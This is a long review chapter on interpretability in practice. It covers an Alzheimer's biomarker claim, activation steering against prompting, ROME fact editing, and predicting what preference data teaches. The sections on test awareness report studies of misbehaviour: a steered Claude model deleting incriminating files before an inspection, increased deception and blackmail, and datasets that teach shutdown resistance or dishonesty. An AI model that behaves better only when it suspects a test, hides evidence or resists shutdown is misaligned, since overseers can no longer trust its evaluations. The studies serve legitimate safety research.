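Goodfire overstates the novelty of its finding when it calls fragment length a novel class of biomarker for Alzheimer's and says that the existing literature had tied the disease to methylation but not to fragment length. The same review of DNA fragments describes an exploratory study that found significantly less DNA at two typical lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs, in people with Alzheimer's than in healthy older people. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) had also looked at fragment length in another condition that affects the brain, comparing 48 people who had just had a stroke with 20 healthy people.

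By contrast, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* found little difference in fragment length between 35 people with Alzheimer's (median 167 base pairs) and 35 without (median 165), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.451). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because ranking removes any overall difference in length. The 11 measures record which regions of a person's genome have unusually short or long fragments compared with that person's other regions. Goodfire's hypothesis about these regions does seem to be new, even though the general idea was not.

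The contribution of the interpretability work is harder to judge. Goodfire presents it as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. Fragment length was already a standard measure in cancer research, so a statistician could have tried it alongside methylation and cell types without looking inside Pleiades, and would have ended up with much the same table. Davis made a similar objection to the knot theorem. Examining Pleiades gave the researchers a reason to look at fragment length, but they didn't compare this approach with trying the usual measures.

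### Replication and rival tests

Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger groups was under way. Its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for potential customers, also describes the biomarkers as "currently undergoing experimental validation" and promises a publication. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published the results.

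Prima Mente is also testing Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Success there would support the model, but it wouldn't show that fragment length was the reason. Pleiades can use methylation and much else, so the researchers would also need to report how well the 11 measures performed on their own.

Other groups have collected far more data on DNA fragments. Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026), in *Cell free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection*, examined 1,576 people, including some with neurodegenerative conditions, although their main example was liver disease. Data like these may be hard to use for a replication, because the study of 1,446 people read each position in the genome only once or twice on average, which is probably too little to measure fragment lengths reliably in one small region.

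Even if the signal is real, it has to compete with established blood tests. The Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that the US regulator had cleared no such test in early 2025 but had cleared four by September 2026. The first measured the ratio of two proteins, pTau217 and beta-amyloid, and the latest measures pTau217. GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rose to 97% in combination with protein markers such as pTau217. The increase shows what the proteins add to Pleiades, but the magazine gives no figure for the proteins alone, so a doctor who can already order a protein test can't tell from these results how much Pleiades would add.

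### From a model's statistics to experiments

A model can predict biological data well without representing what causes what. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C, so that their activity rises and falls together. A model can then learn to predict C from B. A feature linking B to C would correctly describe how the model makes its prediction, but a drug that turned down B would have no effect on C.

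*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. SAE features from both models matched known groups of genes that work together and proteins that interact. Kendiukhov then compared the features with laboratory experiments in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. The test covered 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The features responded in a way that was specific to the genes a factor controls for only 3 of the 48, or 5 with a control that used several tissues.

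In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features and measured the effects on later ones. The effects matched the direction found in the same kind of experiment for 56.4% of genes, compared with about half for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others.

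The SAEs may be partly responsible, since they can miss features, as Korznikov and colleagues found. Either way, a researcher who had relied on the matches with known biology would have been far too confident in using these features to identify causes. The check used experiments that other laboratories had already done. Researchers with a hypothesis from a model can often look for such data before paying for a new experiment.

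Hu and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis drawn from a model independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself. Few hypotheses from biology models have passed such a test. Another database supports the two missing Swiss-Prot labels. The proposed binding sites, the nanobody amino acids and the Alzheimer's measures are more original, but no published laboratory work appears to have confirmed them yet.

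A useful first experiment on the Alzheimer's measures would be to divide one person's blood sample between several tubes and process each one differently. If the 11 measures varied as much between the tubes as they do between patients and healthy people, handling would be a serious rival explanation. If they hardly varied, researchers could grow healthy and diseased brain cells in dishes and check whether the diseased ones release shorter fragments from the same regions of the genome when they die.

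## Changing a trained model by steering and editing

Anyone who runs a language model can quickly test whether an internal direction controls its behaviour, whereas a hypothesis from a biology model has to be tested in a laboratory. Steering changes a trained model's activations while it runs, and has no further effect once the developer switches it off. Editing changes the weights, so its effect lasts. Researchers swapped Claude's internal representation of Texas for that of California to test an explanation. When the change itself is the goal, both methods need some advantage over simply telling the model what to do.

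### How steering works

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activations h with

h' = h + αv

where v is a direction and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α suppresses whatever v represents. Developers usually add αv to the running total at every token.

The simplest way to get the steering vector v is to take the model's mean activation on texts that show the behaviour and subtract its mean activation on texts that don't. Sometimes a single pair of contrasting prompts is enough. Other options are a probe's weights, the decoder direction of an SAE feature, or a direction trained to make the model more likely to produce a set of example responses.

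The choice of texts and positions matters too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the activations used to build v, on three models and four families of tasks, and found large differences in how well steering worked. The best activations came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, not just from any text in which the behaviour appeared.

The two-neuron layer with overlapping directions for French, football and tax illustrates why a large α does damage. In this example, the layer is processing an English text about football, and a developer steers it towards French with v = (1, 0).

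| α | Activations | French reads | Football reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0 |

When α is 2, the layer represents French strongly but no longer represents the topic. Directions in a real layer overlap much less, but there are thousands of them, and a v estimated from examples also includes other differences between the two sets of texts.

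Developers therefore choose α by trying several strengths on one set of prompts, measuring both the behaviour and the quality of the answers, and testing the best strength on new prompts. They can choose the layer the same way. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and kept the one that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the model's score on a test of general ability.

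*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logic, whether or not the conclusions were believable. The models' writing stayed mostly fluent with α between about 0.4 and 0.6 and clearly deteriorated at 0.8 and above. Their factual knowledge suffered more than their formal logic. These α values don't carry over to other experiments, because the effect of α depends on the length of v and the size of the model's activations.

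### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the first large comparison of steering with its rivals. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of SAE features. The model received an ordinary instruction and had to work the concept into its answer. A second model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

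3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give a total of 1.2. A zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a model that writes well about the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. In the table, LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute and trains a small addition to the weights, and ReFT-r1 is a direction trained for both detection and steering.

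| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every internal method at steering. ReFT-r1 came close on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, which was much better at following prompts. For every steering method, a larger α made the model follow the instruction less well.

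The linear probe was almost the best at detection but one of the worst at steering. As with other probing results, the model may not use the direction the probe found.

The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels, which are often shallow or wrong, and steering with a mislabelled feature will fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. Features chosen this way scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the new labels. The LoRA score came from the old labels, so it isn't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a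 feature does than for running a product.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did beat prompting on AxBench. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method uses a small probe to set the strength at each token:

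h' = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v at every layer until the activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. This scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. The lead on the larger model is only 4%, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. On a test of formatting instructions, the method did not consistently beat prompting. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of the instructions with the best steering, 85.7% with prompting and 93.1% with a combination of the two. The method learns from prompts that already work, so a developer still has to find such a prompt first.

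Zhu and Zhu instead steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. On four models and five tasks, this often kept most of the control that came from steering every token and did less harm to general ability. In one example, the steered model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. The early steering could also change the format of the final answer, even after a long stretch of reasoning.

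When they compared steering with prompting, the better method depended on the task. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box. Steering was better at making models refuse harmful requests and give mathematical answers in plain text. Models tend to box such answers anyway, so Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering helps most when an instruction goes against a model's habits. The experiment on judging arguments by their logic fits this idea, since models tend to favour believable conclusions. On English problems, steering scored 95 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 98 with Gemma 2 9B, while prompting the models to reason step by step scored 82 and 70. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher than steering with both models.

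The AxBench ranking still holds for simple steering directions, which perform worse than a good prompt on most tasks. For example, prompting is a better way to make a chatbot more polite.

### Steering against awareness of tests

Prompting is less useful for changing whether a model thinks it is being tested, because telling the model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. Steering can suppress the suspicion without changing the scenario.

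Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of them it said that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company used steering to suppress this awareness. Some of the steering directions came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". Other directions were SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content.

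Steering against any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against several of them also made it misbehave, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios and in 8–9% at most. In one scenario, the model had been leaking a company's techniques and had a chance to delete the incriminating files before an inspection. Without steering, it refused. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unsteered answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when it doesn't state it.

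As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in tests of financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, so the new model did better even when steering made it less suspicious. In longer conversations, the steered model followed harmful instructions more often but did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

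This is fairly good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, and that most of it didn't. The 8–9% figure is less reliable as a measure of how much did, because Anthropic chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output, and the figure is the highest result from several directions. The model also deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when it misbehaves unprompted, so the steering may simply have impaired its judgement.

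A later replication casts more doubt on the control. UK AISI (2026) repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to a summary by the news site gentic.news, directions unrelated to tests, such as one about shelf placement, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the directions for test awareness did. If so, random SAE features may be too weak a comparison, and researchers need to build controls the same way they build the real direction, but from pairs of prompts on an unrelated subject.

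A model organism allows a cleaner test because the researchers know how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code mainly when it detects a test. Steering made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers took the steering direction from the version of the model that existed before this training, so the method doesn't depend on examples of the behaviour it is meant to reveal. The researchers deliberately trained in this harmless behaviour, so the result may not extend to models that learned to detect tests on their own.

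Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. According to its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing awareness of being tested made Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to obey harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic adds that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and suppression would exaggerate the danger. Mowshowitz also notes that steering reduced the model's written mentions of tests more than its unstated awareness of them. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a review in which suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in other recent models.

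Outside researchers use the same technique to check their own measurements. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models hid this bias because they recognised the test. Suppressing that recognition did not raise the measured bias in either of the two models the researchers could steer. But the effect of steering varies widely between models. When *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered models to be more suspicious, their remarks about tests increased more than three times as much in a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 as in the 32-billion version. A null result therefore means little unless the researchers also show the steering worked on that model.

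Steering may also be more useful in audits than it was in AuditBench, where models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) built a new honesty direction from different examples and adjusted the steering strength to the model's existing activations. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, the agent's success rate rose to between 83% and 91%, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the original honesty tool. This is about as good as the best black-box tool, text continuation, was on the easiest of these models. A poor result for steering can therefore depend heavily on which direction researchers tested.

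### Editing a fact in the weights

Steering suits general tendencies such as suspicion or politeness, but a developer can permanently change a single fact a model has learned by editing its weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), in 2022. For instance, it can change the Eiffel Tower's location in a model's answers from Paris to Rome.

ROME treats the last grid of weights in an MLP, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads the end of the name "Eiffel Tower", the MLP's neurons have a list of activations k, which acts as the key. The grid turns the key into a value, Wk, which the MLP adds to the running total. ROME first finds a new value, t, that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes the grid:

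W' = W + (t − Wk)uᵀ

Here u is a list of numbers chosen so that u · k = 1, and (t − Wk)uᵀ is a rank-one grid, meaning that each entry is the product of one number from t − Wk and one from u. So W'k = Wk + (t − Wk) = t, as intended.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and its value is also (1, 0), where the value's first number promotes "Paris" and its second promotes "Rome". The target t is (0, 1), so the edit has to add (−1, 1) to the value. The simplest choice of u is the key itself, (1, 0). But if the Louvre's key is (0.6, 0.8), the edit also adds 0.6 × (−1, 1) to the Louvre's value. If that value was (1, 0), it becomes (0.4, 0.6), and the model now puts the Louvre in Rome. Choosing u = (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product with the Eiffel Tower's key is still 1 and its dot product with the Louvre's key is 0.

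ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a u that disturbs other keys as little as possible. It can't protect them all, since a real grid handles far more keys than it has dimensions.

Side effects also arise because facts depend on each other. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also give a different answer about which river flows past it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Repeated edits also damage the model. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME and a related method to edit one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their general ability, then deteriorated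 abruptly.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model could no longer answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered. On average, restoring the MLPs in the early and middle layers helped most, so they edited there.

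Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect.

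The tracing results didn't predict how well the edits worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer. It achieved 99% of the possible change in probability at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little when they used other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. It never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, it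 was better to ignore the tracing results and always edit the same early or middle layers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the same running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others add.

Tracing can correctly show where a model carries a fact and still mislead developers about where to change it. A successful edit also doesn't confirm that researchers found where the model stored the fact, because the edit would probably have worked in other places too. To show that understanding a model helped them design it, developers would have to compare their change with the same kind of change at a place they chose by trial and error.

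The result doesn't rule out that a fuller explanation would help. Tracing locates information without showing how later layers use it, and GPT-J is small by current standards. Tracing also pointed to the last word of the subject's name, where ROME does work better, on average, than at other words. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

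## Predicting what training data will teach

Steering and editing change what a model has already learned. If developers knew beforehand which habits a dataset would teach, they could change the data instead. These habits are hard to predict in preference training, because a dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs of responses, with no reasons given for the preferences.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reasons by comparing features of the chosen and rejected responses. Its main test case is Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 made for its Olmo models. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) had already used SAEs to describe what preference data rewards. Bhalla and colleagues also trained models on the data to test their predictions. Most of them work at Goodfire,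 which calls the method predictive data debugging and is building it into Silico, its platform for people who train models.

### From pairs of responses to predictions

The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They ran it on both responses in every pair and recorded which of about 65,000 SAE features were active. Single features are often too narrow to describe a habit, so they sorted features that tend to occur together into 814 groups, including one for discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

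They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics, using the features of both responses together and ignoring which response was chosen. Sorting by the difference between the responses would have been circular, because every topic would then show a consistent difference.

Next, they scored each feature within each topic. A pair counts as +1 if the feature is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all pairs in the topic, and a group's score is the average over its features. Here is an invented dataset of 2,000 pairs:

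| Feature | Topic | Pairs | Only in chosen | Only in rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Crime fiction | 200 | 20 | 100 | −0.40 |
| Refusal | Everything else | 1,800 | 180 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Bold text | Crime fiction | 200 | 90 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Bold text | Everything else | 1,800 | 810 | 90 | 0.40 |

For refusal, crime fiction scores 0.45 lower than everything else, so training will probably make the model refuse fewer requests for crime fiction. For bold text, the difference is zero. Subtracting the score for everything else removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as those caused by chosen responses being longer. A developer worried about bold text in general would need the score before subtraction, which is 0.40.

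Finally, the researchers split the pairs into two halves and kept an effect only if it had the same sign in both. This check is weak on its own, because if none of the 814 × 512 = 416,768 combinations of group and topic had a real effect, about half would still pass by chance. The researchers therefore also ranked each combination by the smaller of its two effects, because a chance effect is rarely large in both halves.

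The method can also start from the prompt. The researchers group the features of prompts, select the pairs that best fit each group, and compare the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing ordinary requests for advice.

### Checking the predictions by training

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci using direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. They had the model respond to Dolci prompts before and after this training, and measured how much each group of features changed. The predictions matched these changes with an R² of 0.9 when viewed by response feature and 0.58 when viewed by prompt.

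R² is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. Suppose the predicted changes for four groups are −2, −2, 1 and 3, and the actual changes are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The actual changes average zero, so their squared distances from the average add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. R² is then 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

Predictions are harder for rare prompts because a typical group of them makes up about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Those pairs may be too few to change the model noticeably, and what it learns from the rest can easily outweigh their effect.

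The 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because preference training directly makes a model's responses more like the chosen ones. Whatever is more common in the chosen responses should therefore usually become more common in the model's. Counting ordinary words and phrases might predict much of the same change, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report that baseline. They also used the same SAE to make the predictions and measure the results, on prompts from the training data.

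Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test in which researchers added mentions of goblins to about 5% of the training data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and Goodfire reports that its pipeline identified and fixed the problem. But the paper says the researchers detected the goblins using a direction they had built from separate goblin examples. The test therefore shows that they could remove a behavior they already knew about, not that they would have discovered it.

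### Weaker refusals

The most important prediction was that training on Dolci would make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In some pairs the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, often when the request is presented as fiction. One prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a dealer in an imaginary world.

To test the prediction, Bhalla and colleagues measured how often four models gave harmful responses on safety benchmarks. They then repeated the preference training without the 5% of pairs that most strongly rewarded compliance over refusal.

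| Model | Before preference training | After | After, without the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

The last model used a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci. Removing the pairs lowered each model's accuracy on a test of general ability by at most one percentage point. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study from the MATS research programme, found the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B with a separate test of 43,960 queries. The model became safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during preference training.

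Some of the change was welcome. Llama complied with 88.8% of harmless requests before preference training and 98.8% after it. When the researchers left out the 5%, it still complied with 96.0% after training.

This is good evidence that those pairs weakened refusals, but it doesn't test the SAE method. The researchers chose the pairs using a difference-of-means direction for refusal, which anyone who already suspected the problem could have built. In some of the published examples the rejected response is a stock apology, so a text search might have found many of the same pairs.

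### Habits nobody had thought to test

Viewing the data by prompt revealed stranger patterns. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. In other groups, the data rewarded responses for praising confused physics questions, showing knowledge of AI benchmarks, or including links in answers about sensitive topics.

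All four habits became stronger after training. On 100 requests for resources on sensitive topics, the number of links that led nowhere rose from 37 to 412. The model also identified a benchmark from its description 25% of the time, up from 8%. Few developers would have written tests for these habits, and Goodfire reports that its general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change. Finding such habits is the best argument for the method. However, the researchers chose striking cases, which don't show how often the method's predictions about rare prompts are right.

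Removing the suspect pairs barely helped. With the benchmark pairs removed, the model still identified 28% of the benchmarks. The fan-fiction score, which had risen from 3.26 to 3.87, was 3.91 without the fan-fiction group. Removing 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links lowered the number of false links only to 354. Goodfire says its approach finds the "specific clusters of examples responsible", but removing these pairs should have had a larger effect if they were mainly responsible.

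Bhalla and colleagues found much more fan fiction of a similar kind in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that preference training strengthened a tendency the model already had, perhaps through other pairs that reward related behaviour. They could look there only because Ai2 publishes the data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints for its models. Most companies don't, so outsiders couldn't investigate their models in the same way.

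### Tracing a behaviour to single examples

Influence functions work in the other direction, from a known behaviour back to the training examples. They estimate how the behaviour would change if training had left out one example. Suppose a training step on that example would raise one weight by 0.2 and another by 0.1. If the behaviour strengthens by 3 for each unit of the first weight and weakens by 1 for each unit of the second, the example's influence is roughly 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. A full influence function also corrects for how much changing each weight would increase the loss on the rest of the training data. Researchers have to approximate this correction for large models.

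The estimates are often unreliable. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained with and without a set of documents that had a chosen property. The examples that influence functions picked out were relevant on average, but didn't always have the property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points to several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that even a standard text search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks, though it loses on others.

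*Concept Influence* (2026) is more encouraging. In its experiments, removing small sets of training examples flagged by influence functions reliably reduced misaligned behaviour. The paper also measures each example's influence on an internal concept, such as a probe's direction, instead of on a particular output. This found examples closer in meaning to the behaviour, while ordinary influence functions tended to find examples with similar wording and syntax. Gradient-based methods seemed more robust than the alternatives but needed much more compute. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a method that needs less compute, which looks for training examples whose activations differ in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

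Even a perfect ranking of training examples by influence wouldn't fully explain what a model learns. *Where do LLM values come from* examines a case in which Olmo learned to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-ranked pair rewarded compliance and the lowest-ranked pair rewarded refusal, but the ranking doesn't explain why Olmo learned to comply rather than refuse. Every behaviour has a most influential example, so we learn little about what the dataset teaches overall from finding one.

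### Reading the data or training a small model

A developer could also ask a language model to read samples of the data and predict what they will teach. Goodfire's method measures how the responses differ, but what a model will learn from the difference is still a prediction. Goodfire therefore goes too far when it argues that its method can measure what the model will learn, while a language model reading the data has to guess.

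In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models predict what a dataset will teach a model. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets. Training on each one made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look harmless. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

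The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset actually taught, compared with 86% for a leading language model and 50% for guessing. Guessing scores this high because most of the datasets teach several of the eight behaviours. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the language model 57% and guessing 12.5%.

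In 20% of the datasets across the whole collection, all three AI readers missed the intended behaviour, even though they were choosing from a list of eight. Much of the search favoured data that could fool such readers, so this figure can't be taken as the rate of hidden effects in ordinary datasets. But hidden effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

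A small trial run would catch some effects that AI readers miss. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on them, the largest with 14 billion. The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, but for only 53% of those where all three AI readers had missed it, so trial runs are less dependable where developers need them most. The experiment also didn't test for effects that appear only in larger models, since every dataset had to produce its side effect in the small model first.

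A trial run also reveals only what the developer measures. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses short runs and statistics about the data to predict how well fine-tuning will work, but states that it does not assess safety. Comparing SAE features before and after a trial run might reveal behaviors that nobody had written a test for.

No published study seems to have compared all these methods on the same data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) compares its own activation-based method with keyword searches, a language model's judgement and random features, but someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. *Where do LLM values come from* compares gradients, activations and text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model). Activations worked better for preference training, and embeddings for supervised fine-tuning. When the data consisted of faulty code, activations predicted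 moderately well how the model's values would change, while embeddings failed. This supports the idea that a model's internals can reveal effects that the text does not, but the study describes its overall results as somewhat inconclusive. Much of its success may have come from predicting only whether the model would refuse more or less often.

Ye and colleagues offer their collection as a testbed for such comparisons and list the method of Bhalla and colleagues among the candidates. The datasets contain single responses rather than pairs, so that method would have to work without rejected responses.

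## Controlling what a model learns during training

Removing a pair of responses from a dataset removes everything a model would have learned from it, so a developer who drops a pair to prevent flattery may also make the model learn less about accuracy. Goodfire wants to use the model's internals to separate the two effects, so that the model can learn accuracy from the pair without learning flattery.

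### Intentional design

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath describes current practice as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. With the intentional design he proposes, developers would see what the model is about to learn from each example and intervene before it does.

McGrath's example is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training a model on many such texts improves its arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these effects, Goodfire uses the gradient to find how the activations at one layer would have to change to make the text more probable. It then takes the dot product of this change with each SAE feature's direction and multiplies the result by the feature's activation. Suppose the change is (0.3,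 0.5), the arithmetic feature points along (1, 0), the pirate feature points along (0, 1), and both have an activation of 1. The scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so this text promotes pirate speech more than arithmetic. In McGrath's actual example, features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So" also had high scores, although the text was not meant to teach either.

McGrath eventually wants a language model to make the choices. It would read the labels of the features that each example strengthens, compare them with a written description of how the trained model should behave, and decide what to keep. A complaint such as "stop talking like a pirate" could then change the weights without anyone writing new training data. Goodfire's published experiments are simpler because people choose the unwanted behaviour before training starts.

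According to McGrath, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning pirate speech. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he explains that many parts of a network can support pirate speech, so if a developer blocks the gradient halfway through the network, a later layer learns it instead.

Suppose two layers add amounts a and b to the strength of pirate speech. Both start at zero, and a total of 1 fits the training texts best, so the error is (1 − a − b)². Ordinary training raises both to 0.5. If the developer deletes the gradient for a, a stays at zero and b rises to 1. The model talks like a pirate as much as it would after ordinary training, but the cause is now entirely in the second layer, which the developer isn't watching.

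The developer could instead add 1 to the total during training. The error is then (1 − a − b − 1)², which is already zero, so training doesn't change a and b. After training, the developer removes the 1 and the model speaks normally. If the developer adds only 0.6, training raises a + b to 0.4, and some pirate speech remains after the 0.6 is removed.

McGrath calls this principle "not fighting backprop". Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure that calculates gradients. If a developer deletes part of the gradient, the error remains, and training continues to change the model in other ways that reduce it. Adding the missing 1 avoids this because it removes the error itself.

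### Taking a concept out of the reward

Bhalla and colleagues put several such methods into one framework. Much of the later training of language models maximises a reward while penalising changes from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the probability of each response y would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

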